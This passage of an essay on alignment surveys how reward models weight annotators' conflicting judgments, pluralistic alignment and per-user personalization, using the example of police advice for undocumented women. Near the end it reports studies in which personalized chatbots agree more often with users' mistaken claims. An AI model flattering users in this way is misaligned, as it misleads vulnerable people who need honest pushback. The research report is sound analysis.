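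Kong's third complaint is that equal rates are not always fair. She imagines a philosophy department with 30 white men and three Black women among its applicants. Admitting a third of each group would mean ten white men and one Black woman. By one 2016 estimate, only about 40 Black women had ever earned a doctorate in philosophy in the United States. Kong thinks the department may need to admit two or all three of the Black women to counter the effects of past exclusion.

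This objection is to requiring equal selection rates, and multicalibration doesn't require them. A department could use multicalibrated predictions of how well applicants would do and still admit Black women at a higher rate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues suggest combining multicalibration with measures to correct past discrimination. People who think equal rates are fair would disagree with Kong's remedy, but they could use the same predictions.

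Another of her examples raises a more serious problem for multicalibration. A company trains hiring software to predict which applicants will succeed, defined as staying for at least four years and getting at least one promotion. The company rarely promoted Asian women in the past, and many of them left. Multicalibrated software would correctly predict that Asian women are less likely to "succeed" there, and checking more groups would only make it better at predicting the effects of the company's own discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that multicalibration does not deal with unfair data.

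### When people disagree about the right label

Multicalibration compares predictions with outcomes, so it works best when people can agree on what happened. Suppose a company's model predicts that 2 percent of people who follow the chatbot's advice to call the police will end up in deportation proceedings. Among undocumented callers in one county, the true figure is 20 percent. With enough records from these callers, the algorithm would detect and correct the error. Even people who disagree about how much risk is acceptable would agree that the prediction was wrong.

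Usually the company has only annotators' opinions about whether the advice is safe. The "actual probability" in the definition then becomes the chance that an annotator from the company's pool will mark the advice unsafe, which depends on whom the company recruited. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that 10 percent of citizen women and 45 percent of undocumented women mark it unsafe. The overall rate would be about 12 percent in a pool of 95 citizen women and five undocumented women, and 27.5 percent in a pool with equal numbers of each.

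A model trained on the first pool could predict 12 percent and be perfectly calibrated, even for prompts from undocumented women. If it predicted 45 percent for those prompts, matching the judgment of the undocumented annotators, the algorithm would treat that prediction as an error and lower it to 12 percent. Searching more groups of prompts wouldn't help, because the labels for every prompt would still come from the same pool.

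The company could instead record who gave each rating and include groups of annotators in the collection. The model would then have to predict about 10 percent for citizen women and 45 percent for undocumented women, so the majority's ratings would no longer obscure the minority's. This requires a column for immigration status and enough ratings from undocumented women to meet the minimum group size.

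Even then, the algorithm would check categories of people, not standpoints. It can't check how well the model predicts the ratings of people who share a particular analysis, such as one developed by an organization of undocumented women, unless the company also records who shares it.

Both predictions would be accurate, so calibration gives the company no reason to prefer either. The company might give more weight to the undocumented women because they are more likely to know what the police do with callers' details. That is a good reason, but it doesn't come from the ratings. The same women may have no special knowledge about other questions, such as whether a medical reply is safe. The chatbot can give only one reply at a time, so the company still has to decide how much each group's judgment should count.

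## Weighting and combining conflicting judgments

A company that trains a reward model on annotators' choices decides how much each judgment counts, even if nobody there discusses it. Each comparison usually counts once, so someone who makes 500 comparisons has ten times the influence of someone who makes 50. The training method then combines the comparisons by a voting rule that few companies mention.

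### The voting rule inside a reward model

Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) identify this rule in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* using social choice theory, the mathematical study of how groups combine their members' preferences. If the company knows what share of annotators prefers each reply to every other, and the reward model can give any reply any score, the Bradley-Terry model ranks the replies by Borda score. A reply's Borda score is the share of annotators who prefer it to another reply, averaged over the other replies.

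Imagine that the chatbot could tell a woman whose husband beats her to call the police, to call a confidential hotline or to contact an immigrant support group. Everyone within each group of annotators ranks the replies the same way:

| Annotators | Share | First choice | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 55% | Police | Hotline | Support group |
| Immigrants with legal status | 25% | Hotline | Support group | Police |
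| Undocumented immigrants | 20% | Support group | Hotline | Police |

The Borda scores follow from the three possible comparisons:

| Reply | Preferred to police | Preferred to hotline | Preferred to support group | Borda score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Police | – | 55% | 55% | 55 |
| Hotline | 45% | – | 80% | 62.5 |
| Support group | 45% | 20% | – | 32.5 |

The hotline wins, although 55 percent of annotators would rather recommend the police. Nobody ranks the hotline last, and Borda scores favor replies that most people can accept over replies that divide them. In this example the compromise is also the safer advice. Critics object that the Borda rule can reward blandness, and a vague suggestion to "talk to someone you trust" might score well for the same reason.

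Many companies first reduce each comparison to a majority vote and discard the minority votes as noise. Training then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks replies by how many majority contests they win. The police reply wins both of its contests, so it comes first. Taking the majority vote, which looks like data cleaning, would therefore change the chatbot's advice from the hotline to the police.

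Near-copies of a reply can change the result too. If annotators compared five equally good wordings of the hotline reply, each would score 54.2, because each would tie with the other four. The police reply would still score 55 and now win. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to replies that closely resemble others, but the company has to choose how to measure resemblance.

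Real reward models depart from the ideal because they use the same parameters to score every reply. A simple reward model can rank a reply below another even when every annotator prefers the lower-ranked one. Later training can also magnify small differences in score. If two replies start out equally likely and their scores differ by 0.3, strong optimization (a setting of 10 in the standard formula) makes the higher-scoring one about 20 times as likely as the other.

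A comparison also leaves out how much the choice matters to the annotator. A citizen who slightly prefers the police reply counts as much as an undocumented woman who fears deportation. With one comparison from each annotator, a company can't distinguish people who are all indifferent from people split evenly between two strong preferences. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons per annotator would be enough under some assumptions, and that response time may also be informative.

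### How splitting a group changes its influence

Dividing a group of people can change the outcome, just as copying a reply can. Suppose a company gives equal weight to three groups, citizen men, citizen women and undocumented people, and only the undocumented people want the chatbot to warn users about deportation. Support for the warning is 1/3. If the company divides undocumented people into men and women, two of the four groups want the warning and support rises to 1/2, though nobody has changed their mind. With ten undocumented subgroups, support would be 10/12, or 83 percent.

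Dividing every group by the same attribute would avoid this. If the company split all three original groups into English speakers and others, two of six groups would want the warning, which is still 1/3. But many attributes divide some groups more finely than others. Visa type, for example, can divide immigrants into a dozen groups while leaving citizens as one, and a form may list ten Asian ethnicities but only one White category. Under equal weights, the infinite regress therefore becomes a contest for influence, in which a group gains whenever someone subdivides it and loses whenever someone merges it with another.

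Weighting each group by its share of the population solves the problem for groups that don't overlap. Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, give the formula:

overall support = sum over groups of (group's share of the population × support within the group)

If undocumented people are 5 percent of the population, dividing them into groups of 3 and 2 percent doesn't change their combined share. Because that share is so small, the citizens' view almost always prevails.

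The formula fails when groups overlap. In a town of 1,000 adults, 500 might be women, 100 undocumented, and 50 both. Adding up the women and the undocumented people counts the 50 undocumented women twice and leaves out 450 citizen men. The company could use only groups that don't overlap, such as undocumented women and citizen men, but it would lose larger categories, such as women as a whole.

A model can match a population's overall preferences without being accurate for any group within it. Wu and Bodhwani imagine two groups of equal size. In the first, 80 percent of people prefer option A, and in the second, 20 percent do. A model that predicts 20 percent for the first group and 80 percent for the second is off by 60 points for each, but its overall figure of 50 percent is correct. They present this as a mathematical possibility, not something they observed. A chatbot could fail in this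 way if it warned about deportation exactly as often as the population wanted but gave the warning mostly to citizens.

### Four weighting rules

The choice of rule can matter a lot, as the earlier safety ratings of the advice to call the police show. Eight percent of citizen men, 10 percent of citizen women, 30 percent of undocumented men and 45 percent of undocumented women marked the advice unsafe. The example assumes that citizens are 95 percent of the population and that women are half of both the citizens and the undocumented people. In the formulas, *s* is the share of a group that marked the advice unsafe, *n* is the group's share of the population, *K* is the number of groups and *m* is a multiplier for people the company wants to favor.

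The last column shows what happens if the company splits undocumented women into two equal groups, English speakers (30 percent unsafe) and others (60 percent).

| Rule | Combined rating | Four groups | After the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Population share | sum of *n × s* | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| Equal groups | sum of *s*, divided by *K* | 23.3% | 27.6% |
| Worst-off group first | highest *s* | 45% | 60% |
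| Extra weight for undocumented people (*m* = 10) | sum of *m × n × s*, divided by sum of *m × n* | 18.8% | 18.8% |

If the company withdrew any reply with a combined rating above 20 percent, it would keep the advice under the first and last rules and withdraw it under the other two. Raising the multiplier from 10 to 15 would bring the rating under the last rule to 21.6 percent, so the company would withdraw the advice under that rule too.

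Weighting groups by population gives every person equal weight, and nobody can gain by redrawing the groups. The main objection is that people who face no danger can outvote people who do.

The argument for weighting groups equally is that a view should be considered however few people hold it. But equal weighting gives each person in a small group far more influence than each person in a large one. In the example, each undocumented person has 19 times the influence of each citizen. Nobody chose this ratio, and it would change if the company added another group.

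Putting the worst-off group first prevents a company from making life slightly easier for most users while severely harming a few. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) describes a training method by Ramesh and colleagues that similarly gives priority to whichever groups a model currently serves worst. Dividing people into smaller groups can help this rule by revealing who is badly served, as it did for the women who don't speak English. But if every annotator were their own group, the single unhappiest one would decide. The rule is also very sensitive to chance when groups are small. If every annotator in 40 groups of ten had a 10 percent chance of marking the advice unsafe, there would still be about a 40 percent chance that at least four people in some group marked it unsafe.

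Either of two moral reasons can justify giving some people's judgments extra weight. People whom a reply puts at risk have more at stake, which justifies extra weight on that topic. People who are excluded elsewhere, such as undocumented immigrants who can't vote, may deserve compensation on every topic. Splitting the favored group into smaller groups makes no difference as long as every member keeps the same multiplier. But if a company instead doubled a person's weight for each disadvantage, a disabled undocumented woman would count eight times, and each new item on the list of disadvantages would change the weights. The company would also be assuming that disadvantages combine by simple multiplication, which the American wage figures contradict.

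The main objection to giving some groups' judgments extra weight is that somebody has to decide which groups receive it and how much. A company that can choose both can often get the result it wants.

### Whether some annotators should count more

Standpoint theorists and democrats disagree about extra weight partly because they have different ideas of what annotators are for. Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the first, annotators extend the judgment of a company's staff to cases the staff have no time to read. OpenAI used annotators this way for InstructGPT, a 2022 model, and chose them partly by whether they agreed with its researchers at least 75 percent of the time, which gave the judgments of people rejected for disagreeing a weight of zero.

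In Coyne's second role, annotators provide evidence, for example about whether a reply is harmful. The standpoint theorist's case for unequal weight is most convincing here, because often only people in a particular situation can anticipate how a decision will hurt them, which makes their judgments better evidence than an outsider's. On this view, the company needs a diverse panel rather than one that matches the population.

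Recruiting more outsiders can make the result worse. If 101 annotators judge independently and each has a 60 percent chance of being right, the majority will be right about 98 percent of the time. If each has only a 40 percent chance, because most have never heard of the danger, that falls to about 2 percent. Coyne adds that leaving a group out of such judgments can also be an injustice to its members.

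In the third role, authority, annotators act as a "mini-legislature" whose decisions the company follows even when it disagrees. Nobody elected them, so their authority depends entirely on their being a random, representative sample of the population. The democratic case against giving some annotators extra weight is that it destroys this basis for their authority. If the company multiplied some members' votes by ten, the others could reasonably ask why they should accept the outcome. Many questions about a chatbot's behavior also have no correct answer for an expert to know, so nobody has better evidence about them than anyone else.

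Majority rule is easier to accept for people who lose some votes and win others. But undocumented people who make up 5 percent of a panel may lose every time they disagree with citizens. Coyne mentions the view that minorities should have some influence even when their numbers wouldn't earn them a representative, which is a democratic reason to depart from strict proportionality.

Coyne recommends dividing annotation into separate questions and choosing the annotators' role in each. The company could ask people with relevant experience what happens to undocumented women who call the police, and check their answers against local police policy. It could then ask a representative panel how much risk justifies a warning, and whether every user should see it. Asking only "Is this reply safe?" mixes the factual question with the judgments about risk and warnings. Some questions will be hard to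 divide, since people may disagree about whether something counts as a harm.

Multiplying annotators' votes according to a demographic label is a poor way to act on the standpoint theorist's argument. It would give ten votes to an undocumented woman who has never thought about the police and only one to a citizen who has spent years working in a shelter. Asking annotators what they know about the topic would be a better way.

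### An experiment with 1,095 participants

In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) compared how much the choice of raters and technical choices change a model. In the study, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five chatbot replies to prompts about gender. They rated each reply for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in all. People who rated the same reply disagreed about 85 percent of the time.

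Men rated the replies as 18 percent less toxic than women did. Conservatives rated them as 27 percent more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. These figures come from a statistical model of ordered ratings, so they probably describe odds rather than points on the five-point scale.

Ali and colleagues then trained versions of seven small and medium-sized models on different groups' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than models trained on men's. Training on liberals' ratings instead of conservatives' raised emotional awareness by 0.049, and training on White participants' ratings instead of Black participants' raised it by 0.046.

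Some technical choices had larger effects. The table shows how far training reduced toxicity, compared with an untrained model, when the researchers handled disagreement in different ways:

| Treatment of disagreement | Reduction in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Use the majority rating | 0.158 |
| Use the first person's rating | 0.146 |
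| Keep only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Replacing majority votes with the full set of ratings had an effect of 0.084, more than twice that of replacing men's ratings with women's. Reducing the five-point scale to two options lowered the benefit from 0.242 to 0.198. When the researchers trained for low toxicity and emotional awareness together, a method that learns directly from comparisons reduced toxicity by 0.159, while one that scores batches of replies reduced it by only 0.020.

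Training on only the unanimous ratings may have worked badly because few replies had them, which left little training data. A shortage of data can't fully explain why majority voting did poorly, because averaging also leaves one rating per reply and worked almost as well as keeping every rating. If a third of raters find a reply very toxic, a majority vote discards that information, while an average keeps some of it.

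Another language model, GPT-4o-mini, scored the trained models' replies, so "less toxic" means less toxic by its standard. Ali and colleagues found that it agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but the experts have a social position too. Ali and colleagues describe the results of training on liberal, White and female raters as improvements, but the results could equally mean that those raters' standards were closer to GPT-4o-mini's. The experiment also compared one attribute at a time, so it can't show how a model trained on Black women's ratings would behave.

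### Tests of demographic and welfare weights

Citizens' assemblies often use sortition, a lottery designed to produce a representative panel. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, applied it to the PRISM dataset. Starting with 1,394 raters, they drew a panel of 145 that roughly matched American adults on seven attributes, including ethnicity, religion and age. They trained one model on the panel's choices alone. For another, they kept everybody's choices but weighted each rater by the probability that the lottery would select them:

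training loss = sum of (rater's selection probability × rater's average loss), divided by the sum of the probabilities

The test used 3,000 questions based on 75 principles that about 1,000 American adults had helped to write. A language model compared the replies of both models with those of a model trained on all the raters without weights. It rated the panel's model better 62 percent of the time and the weighted model better 52 percent of the time.

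The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of demographic weights. In the unweighted model, raters who made more comparisons had more influence. Both new models removed that difference, which might account for some of the gain. The panel had American demographic proportions, but only 56 of its 145 members were in the United States.

Each quota also covered only one attribute, so a panel could meet the quotas for women and for Black members without including any Black women. Sana and colleagues leave richer quotas to future work.

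A company may also have to decide whose opinions to collect in the first place. Ding, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Who Should We Listen to More?*, start with a language model that guesses what each person would prefer, then choose which guesses to replace with real answers. They choose the answers that most increase total welfare:

welfare = sum over people of *w* × (*u* + 0.5)^ρ / ρ

Here *u* is how accurately the training data represent a person's preferences, and *w* is larger for members of a group the company designates. When ρ is 1 and everyone has the same *w*, the method maximizes average accuracy. Lower values of ρ favor people the data represent poorly, and at very low values the method puts the worst-represented person first. With ρ at −5, someone at 77 percent accuracy gets about 26 percent more priority than someone at 82 percent.

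Helping a designated group conflicted with helping the worst-represented people. With a budget for a fifth of the answers and ρ at 1, doubling the designated group's weight raised the accuracy of its data by 9 to 10 points but lowered accuracy for the worst-represented tenth of people and on average. Lowering ρ to −5 recovered 1.2 to 1.5 points for the worst-represented but somewhat reduced accuracy for the designated group.

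The choice of priorities hardly affected the trained model's accuracy. In the two collections where Ding and colleagues compared four settings, no accuracy measure varied by more than 0.13 points. The experiment also used invented characters with computer-generated preferences, and the designated group was a random tenth of them. It therefore shows how the weights work but provides little evidence about real disadvantaged groups.

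In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) used language models to estimate national survey results and compared weighting demographic groups by population with weighting them equally. They simulated several people in each group and combined the groups' answers. Equal weights were slightly more accurate across more than 28,000 country-question pairs. For one model, the average error was 0.268 with equal weights and 0.275 with population weights.

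This result is strange, since surveys count people, not groups. Wu and colleagues found that the simulations were less accurate for larger groups, so population weights gave the most influence to the least accurate estimates. They say that equal weighting is not a universal rule of fairness. Their population weights were also rough, because the researchers multiplied separate figures for each attribute. If half of a country's people are women and 10 percent belong to a minority religion, this method assumes that 5 percent are women of that religion, whatever the real share is.

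*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) offers a way to tell when extra weight would do any good. Its formula estimates how welfare would change if a company gave one person's answer to one question slightly more weight:

effect on welfare = (person's chance of preferring a reply − model's prediction) × how much welfare depends on that question

If either part is zero, extra weight has no effect. Undocumented women's views on calling the police could score high on both parts, while their views on recipes probably would not. The formula therefore supports weights that vary by topic. The company still has to make a moral choice about whose welfare counts, and how much, before it can calculate the second part.

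### Preserving disagreement

Pluralistic alignment tries to represent differing human values instead of averaging them into one set. Wu and Bodhwani describe three forms:

- Overton pluralism covers the range of views that people hold on a question. The name comes from the "Overton window", the range of opinions acceptable in public debate.
- Steerable pluralism lets someone specify a perspective, which the model then follows faithfully.
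- Distributional pluralism gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population would give it.

An Overton reply about a violent husband could recommend calling the police, explain the risk this carries for people without legal status, and give the number of a confidential hotline. The company wouldn't have to weigh these views against one another, but it would have to decide which ones to include and which to put first. This works well when there is room for several options, but it doesn't help when the chatbot must either answer a request or refuse it.

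Distributional pluralism would be a bad choice for the same question. If 55 percent of people favored the police reply, the chatbot would give that reply to 55 percent of users, whatever their immigration status, and a woman's safety would depend on chance.

Wu and Bodhwani reviewed 70 works and found 29 that both stated one of these aims and tested it against real people's views. Four of the 29 studied Overton pluralism, all for whole populations. None tested whether a model covered the range of views within a country or a subgroup, such as undocumented women's differing opinions about the police.

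Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, propose preserving disagreement without naming any groups. They train several reward models and give each a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of replies, the weighted share of reward models that score one reply higher matches the share of annotators who prefer it. If 45 percent of annotators prefer the hotline to the police, reward models with 45 percent of the weight should score the hotline higher. The company can then train a version of the chatbot on each reward model. It can show users replies from several versions, choose one version to suit the user, or pick a version at random.

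The error is the squared gap between the two shares, averaged over all pairs. Finding a set of reward models with no error can take an impractical amount of computing, but a small set can keep the error low. The number of reward models needed is inversely proportional to the permitted error and doesn't depend on the number of annotators.

In tests on four datasets, sets of two to four reward models often matched annotators' opinions better than any single model that always picks the majority opinion. Such a model is a fairly weak baseline because it treats every split opinion as unanimous. One of the datasets used scores from other models instead of human ratings.

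Without group labels, nobody can increase a group's influence by splitting it, and the company doesn't need to keep a list of undocumented annotators. But every annotator counts equally, so a group with few annotators has little influence, and the company can't correct for this without knowing which annotators belong to the group.

The company also can't recover the groups from the comparisons. In the example with three replies, these two populations produce exactly the same share of votes for every pair:

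| Ranking, from best to worst | First population | Second population |
|---|---|---|
| Police, hotline, support group | 55% | 35% |
| Hotline, police, support group | 0% | 20% |
| Hotline, support group, police | 25% | 25% |
| Support group, hotline, police | 20% | 0% |
| Support group, police, hotline | 0% | 20% |

In the first population, everyone who prefers the support group ranks the police last. In the second, everyone who prefers the support group would choose the police next. A pairwise calibrated set could represent either population, so it could replace the undocumented annotators' view with one that none of them holds. Halpern and colleagues acknowledge that many populations fit the same comparisons, and aim only to match the votes.

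Since the method averages its squared error over all prompts, it can also miss a disagreement that rarely arises. If 1 percent of prompts concern the police and the reward models are wrong by 30 percentage points on each, this adds only 0.0009 to the average. The method also allows a company to keep out extreme views by removing reward models that disagree unusually often with the population. But a reward model may disagree often because it reflects a minority's knowledge or because it reflects extreme views, and the company can't tell which from the votes alone.

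A company could train a chatbot without labels, then recruit a separate group of volunteers to test it and ask them about their immigration status. The company would learn whether undocumented women found the advice safe, without attaching their status to the training data.

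## Whether an AI tailored to each user avoids the choice

A company needs a rule for weighting people's judgments only if every user gets the same chatbot. It could instead tailor the chatbot to each user. If dividing people into groups ends at the individual anyway, the company could start with individuals and never have to choose, weight or represent a group.

### The case for serving each user

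Personalized alignment, which fits an AI's behavior to each user's values or preferences, could solve several problems. If each undocumented woman had a chatbot that followed her own values, she wouldn't need to win a vote, and nobody could reduce her influence by merging her group with another. The company also wouldn't have to guess her opinions from demographic labels, which predict an annotator's ratings much less well than knowing who the individual annotator is.

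Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Personalisation within bounds* that ordinary training already tailors chatbots to their annotators. In one project they cite, five contractors supplied half of the data, and in another about 20 workers supplied 80 percent. They call this the "tyranny of the crowdworker". Tailoring the chatbot to each user would at least fit it to the person who has to live with its advice. Two users who disagree about how far to trust the police could each get a reply that suits them, and neither would have to accept the other's judgment.

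### How a chatbot learns one user's preferences

The simplest method is to put a profile of the user into the prompt, such as a list of her values or extracts from her earlier conversations. A second method gives each user an embedding, a list of numbers that the model learns during training and then receives along with that user's requests.

The third method builds each person's reward model from a few shared components. Training on many people's comparisons produces the components, which might score qualities such as brevity or formality, although in practice they often have no obvious meaning. Each user then has a personal set of weights, *w*:

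user's reward for a reply = *w*₁ × score on component 1 + *w*₂ × score on component 2 + …

For a new user, the company only has to estimate a few weights instead of training a whole reward model.

Suppose there are two components, one scoring how firmly a reply directs the user to official help and the other scoring how well it protects her privacy. The police reply scores one point higher than the hotline reply on official help and one point lower on privacy. The average user weights official help at 1.5 and privacy at 0.5, so the police reply leads by 1.5 − 0.5 = 1 point. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average user has a 73 percent chance of preferring it.

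A new user makes five comparisons like this one and picks the hotline in four. Her choices alone suggest a 20 percent chance that she prefers the police reply. But five choices are weak evidence, and if she had picked the hotline every time, the weights that best fit her choices would be infinite. The company therefore looks for weights that explain her choices without straying far from the average, by minimizing:

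−(sum of the log probabilities of her choices) + λ × [(*w*₁ − 1.5)² + (*w*₂ − 0.5)²]

The number λ sets how strongly the average pulls on her estimate. With λ at 1, her weights come out at 0.89 and 1.11.

| Evidence used | Estimated chance that she prefers the police reply |
|---|---|
| Average user's weights only | 73% |
| Her five choices only | 20% |
| Her five choices and the average | 44% |
| 50 choices in the same proportion and the average | 24% |

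If she had picked the hotline in three of the five comparisons, the combined estimate would be 56 percent, and the chatbot would recommend the police, contrary to most of her choices.

Other methods also borrow from other people. *Federated Variational Preference Alignment with Gumbel-Softmax Prior for Personalized User Preferences* (Koo, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that pulls its estimate of each user's preferences toward a mixture of the estimates for other users, and learns which users to draw on most. *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (Lee, Kweon and colleagues, 2026) presents this sharing as an advantage, because people with little data benefit from patterns in the rest of the population. That is probably true for most users, but a user in unusual circumstances has to supply more evidence than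 a typical user before the chatbot serves her equally well.

### How well tailoring worked in 2026

Tailoring models to individual users has brought only small gains in predicting real people's choices. On the PRISM dataset, where users averaged only 5.7 conversations each, Lee and colleagues predicted choices with 61.8 percent accuracy, compared with 60.1 percent for a model that treated everyone alike. The gain was larger, from 90.4 to 95.3 percent, on a dataset where the researchers could control how diverse users' preferences were. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether tailored methods beat ordinary ones, and links the tailored methods' success to diversity among users.

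Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, divided each user's weights into a population part and a personal part, as in the example above. The personal part did not reliably improve predictions on PRISM or Community Alignment, even for Community Alignment users with at least 200 comparisons. For new users with five comparisons, adding a personal part to the population part lowered prediction accuracy by 1.2 percentage points.

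The same method easily detected strong personal preferences that the researchers had planted in artificial data. Real users' preferences may therefore differ less consistently than the planted ones, or in ways this method can't detect. Eldagla and colleagues also found a formatting error in the code for an earlier method. The code stored preferred replies as plain text and rejected replies as lists with brackets, so a model could identify the preferred reply from the punctuation. When they corrected the error, accuracy fell from about 98 percent to about 59 percent.

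These results weaken the argument from annotators' identities. Past ratings make it easy to identify someone who rates everything harshly, which helps a model predict that person's next rating. But harshness cancels out when the same person compares two replies, so a model can capture an annotator's rating habits well and still fail to predict which reply that person would choose.

Another doubt is whether reward models can tell what a particular user wants. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tests this with pairs of replies of similar general quality, only one of which meets a user's stated needs. The best reward model picked the right reply 75.94 percent of the time in its best subject area. But most of the tests didn't show the models the user's profile, so much of that score must reflect what people in general would want. Adding users' raw histories to the prompt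 lowered accuracy. Having another model turn the history into a list of criteria restored accuracy and often raised it above the original level.

Selecting relevant information also helped in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (Poole and Jahanbakhsh, 2026), a November study that measured people's values directly. The researchers used a 57-item questionnaire to score 959 Americans on 19 values, such as achievement and tolerance, and chose 152 of the most varied profiles. For each request, their method multiplies each value's importance to the user by its relevance to the request (0, 0.5 or 1) and steers the reply toward the two values with the highest products. The table shows how well the values in the replies matched the users' own, on a scale from −1 to 1.

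| What the model received | Match with the user's values |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the user | 0.13 |
| Age, gender, politics and ethnicity | 0.13 |
| All 19 values | 0.29 |
| The most relevant values | 0.37 |
| The most relevant values, plus training on each | 0.52 |

Demographic details added almost nothing, which supports the case for tailoring to individuals. But another language model scored the match, and human readers saw a smaller change. When the model received only the relevant values, people rated those values 0.19 points stronger on a six-point scale in its replies. The method worked least well for users who care most about power, status and achievement. Poole and Jahanbakhsh suspect that ordinary training had already made the model cautious and considerate. If so, tailoring starts from values that someone else chose, and those values are closer to some users' own than to others'.

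Better methods may overcome much of this. Suppose they do, and every chatbot learns exactly what its user wants.

### People outside the conversation

If the violent husband also uses the chatbot and asks how to persuade his wife to stay, a perfectly tailored reply serves his values, and no weight in his reward model represents her interests. *OP-Bench* (2026), a test for excessive personalization, counts it as a failure if a chatbot always takes the user's side in moral or social disputes. That standard can't come from the user, who may want a chatbot that always takes his side.

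A defender of tailoring can reply that lawyers and friends also take sides, that the wife can have her own chatbot, and that the company can forbid help with violence while tailoring everything else. That may be enough for an argument between neighbors about a fence. But lawyers for opposing sides work under the same rules and before the same judge, and the wife may have no safe way to use a chatbot. The company also has to decide whether "help me persuade her to stay" is a request for help with violence. Its answer affects both spouses, so it can't tailor the rule to either of them.

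### Limits and defaults

Kirk and colleagues accept that some rules must apply to everyone and propose "personalisation within bounds". In their three-tier framework, national or international authorities set limits that nobody can change, the provider may add its own restrictions or requirements, and users tailor what remains. They intend the scheme to provide the benefits of tailoring, such as usefulness and more control for users, while limiting risks such as dependence and profiling.

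Defenders of tailoring can accept these tiers but keep the rules in the upper two to a minimum. Legislatures already decide what is illegal, and a user who dislikes one provider's rules can switch to another. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) supports part of this reply. In its test on survey data, one measure of how well the market served users improved as the number of providers grew. But fit still varied among demographic groups, and the models tested were not actually competing for users.

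Competition also does little for someone the chatbot doesn't yet know. A woman who asks for help for the first time has made no comparisons, so in the worked example she gets the average user's weights and a recommendation to call the police. She may also have good reason not to let a company store her profile. Koo and colleagues' method reduces the risk by keeping the raw data on users' devices, though their server still collects a statistical summary from each device. The people who share the least data rely most on the default, which the company has to choose before it knows anything about them.

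### Components learned from other people

Changing a user's weights can't help if the components leave out what she cares about. If the company learned its components from citizens who had never considered deportation, there might be no privacy component. In that case, no combination of weights would express the new user's concern, however many comparisons she made. Halpern and colleagues note that any reward model has to generalize from the annotators in its sample to a broader population. This also applies to tailored models built from shared components.

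Personalization can work badly for people with rare preferences. In *PAFO*, Zhao, Ni and colleagues (2026) report that on one benchmark, a personalized reward model predicted majority users' choices correctly 77 percent of the time and minority users' choices 31 percent of the time. Random guessing would have been right half the time, so the model was probably applying the majority's tastes to people who held the opposite ones. Zhao and colleagues then trained a specialized model for each preference group and a single model to imitate them all. Accuracy rose to about 74 percent for the minority and 79 percent for the majority. The final model doesn't need to know which group a user belongs to, but the developer has to sort people into groups to train it.

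The best reply is that learning components requires coverage, not proportional representation. The sample needs enough undocumented women for their concerns to show up, and each user's weights then determine how much those concerns count for that user. The company doesn't have to decide how much undocumented women's votes should count, which is a real advantage over a single reward model. It might also do without preference labels, since *Rethinking Personalized Generation* (2026) used only content from each user's past activity and matched the strongest component-based method on three datasets. But a company still has to decide whose concerns to look for, and a woman's past activity may contain nothing about the police.

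### Preferences shaped by disadvantage

People sometimes stop wanting what they don't expect to get. Philosophers call the resulting preferences adaptive. A woman who has learned that asking for help makes things worse may prefer replies that tell her to be patient with her husband. A chatbot that learns from her choices will give her more of that advice, and the more accurately it predicts her preferences, the more closely its advice will match what she has learned to accept.

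Overriding her would be dangerous as well as disrespectful. She may know that leaving this week is riskier than staying, and an outsider who calls her preference a product of oppression may not understand her circumstances. A defender can add that a chatbot could follow her deeper values instead of her past choices. Poole and Jahanbakhsh want replies to do this, reflecting a user's priorities without simply agreeing with her decisions. But hardship can shape answers to a questionnaire too. A more cautious answer is to respect her decision while making sure she knows about the hotline. The company then has to decide what every user should hear, including users who would prefer not to hear it.

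Tailoring a chatbot to its user may also make it more likely to agree when it should push back. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, counted a reply as inappropriate agreement only if it endorsed something that called for correction or pushback. Across 14 models, placing a matching user profile just before the request raised the rate of inappropriate agreement by 6.97 percentage points. A conversation with a different person also raised it, while long analytical text lowered it slightly, so extra length can't explain the effect. If a woman says she deserved to be hit, a chatbot that has her profile may therefore be more likely to agree.

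*Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) found that personal information made models more open to users' opinions in debates overall, but four of the nine models showed no significant change when users voiced agreement. A company could test for flattery and train against it, but it would need a standard for when a user is wrong, and it can't take that standard from the user.

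### What separate users don't work out together

A standpoint, in the stricter sense, is an analysis that a group develops together. A thousand undocumented women could each have an excellent private chatbot and never learn that others' calls to the police had ended in deportation. Their reward models might share components, but this would only link the women statistically, without their ever having spoken. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that predicting one person's preferences doesn't show that a system represents the disagreements in a population.

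Tailoring could also make such discussions rarer. *A Survey on Personalized Alignment* (2025) lists echo chambers and fragmented public debate among the risks of tailoring. Kirk and colleagues raised a similar concern from experience with social media and news, so it would need to be tested on tailored chatbots.

Defenders of tailoring can point out that people can use a chatbot and also attend meetings. A tailored chatbot could even tell a woman about a local organization of undocumented women, or use the organization's published guidance. Using the guidance would bring the group's analysis to people who could never attend its meetings. But it would also make the chatbot depend on the group's collective work, and someone would have to decide which organization's guidance to trust.

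### From personal models to a jury

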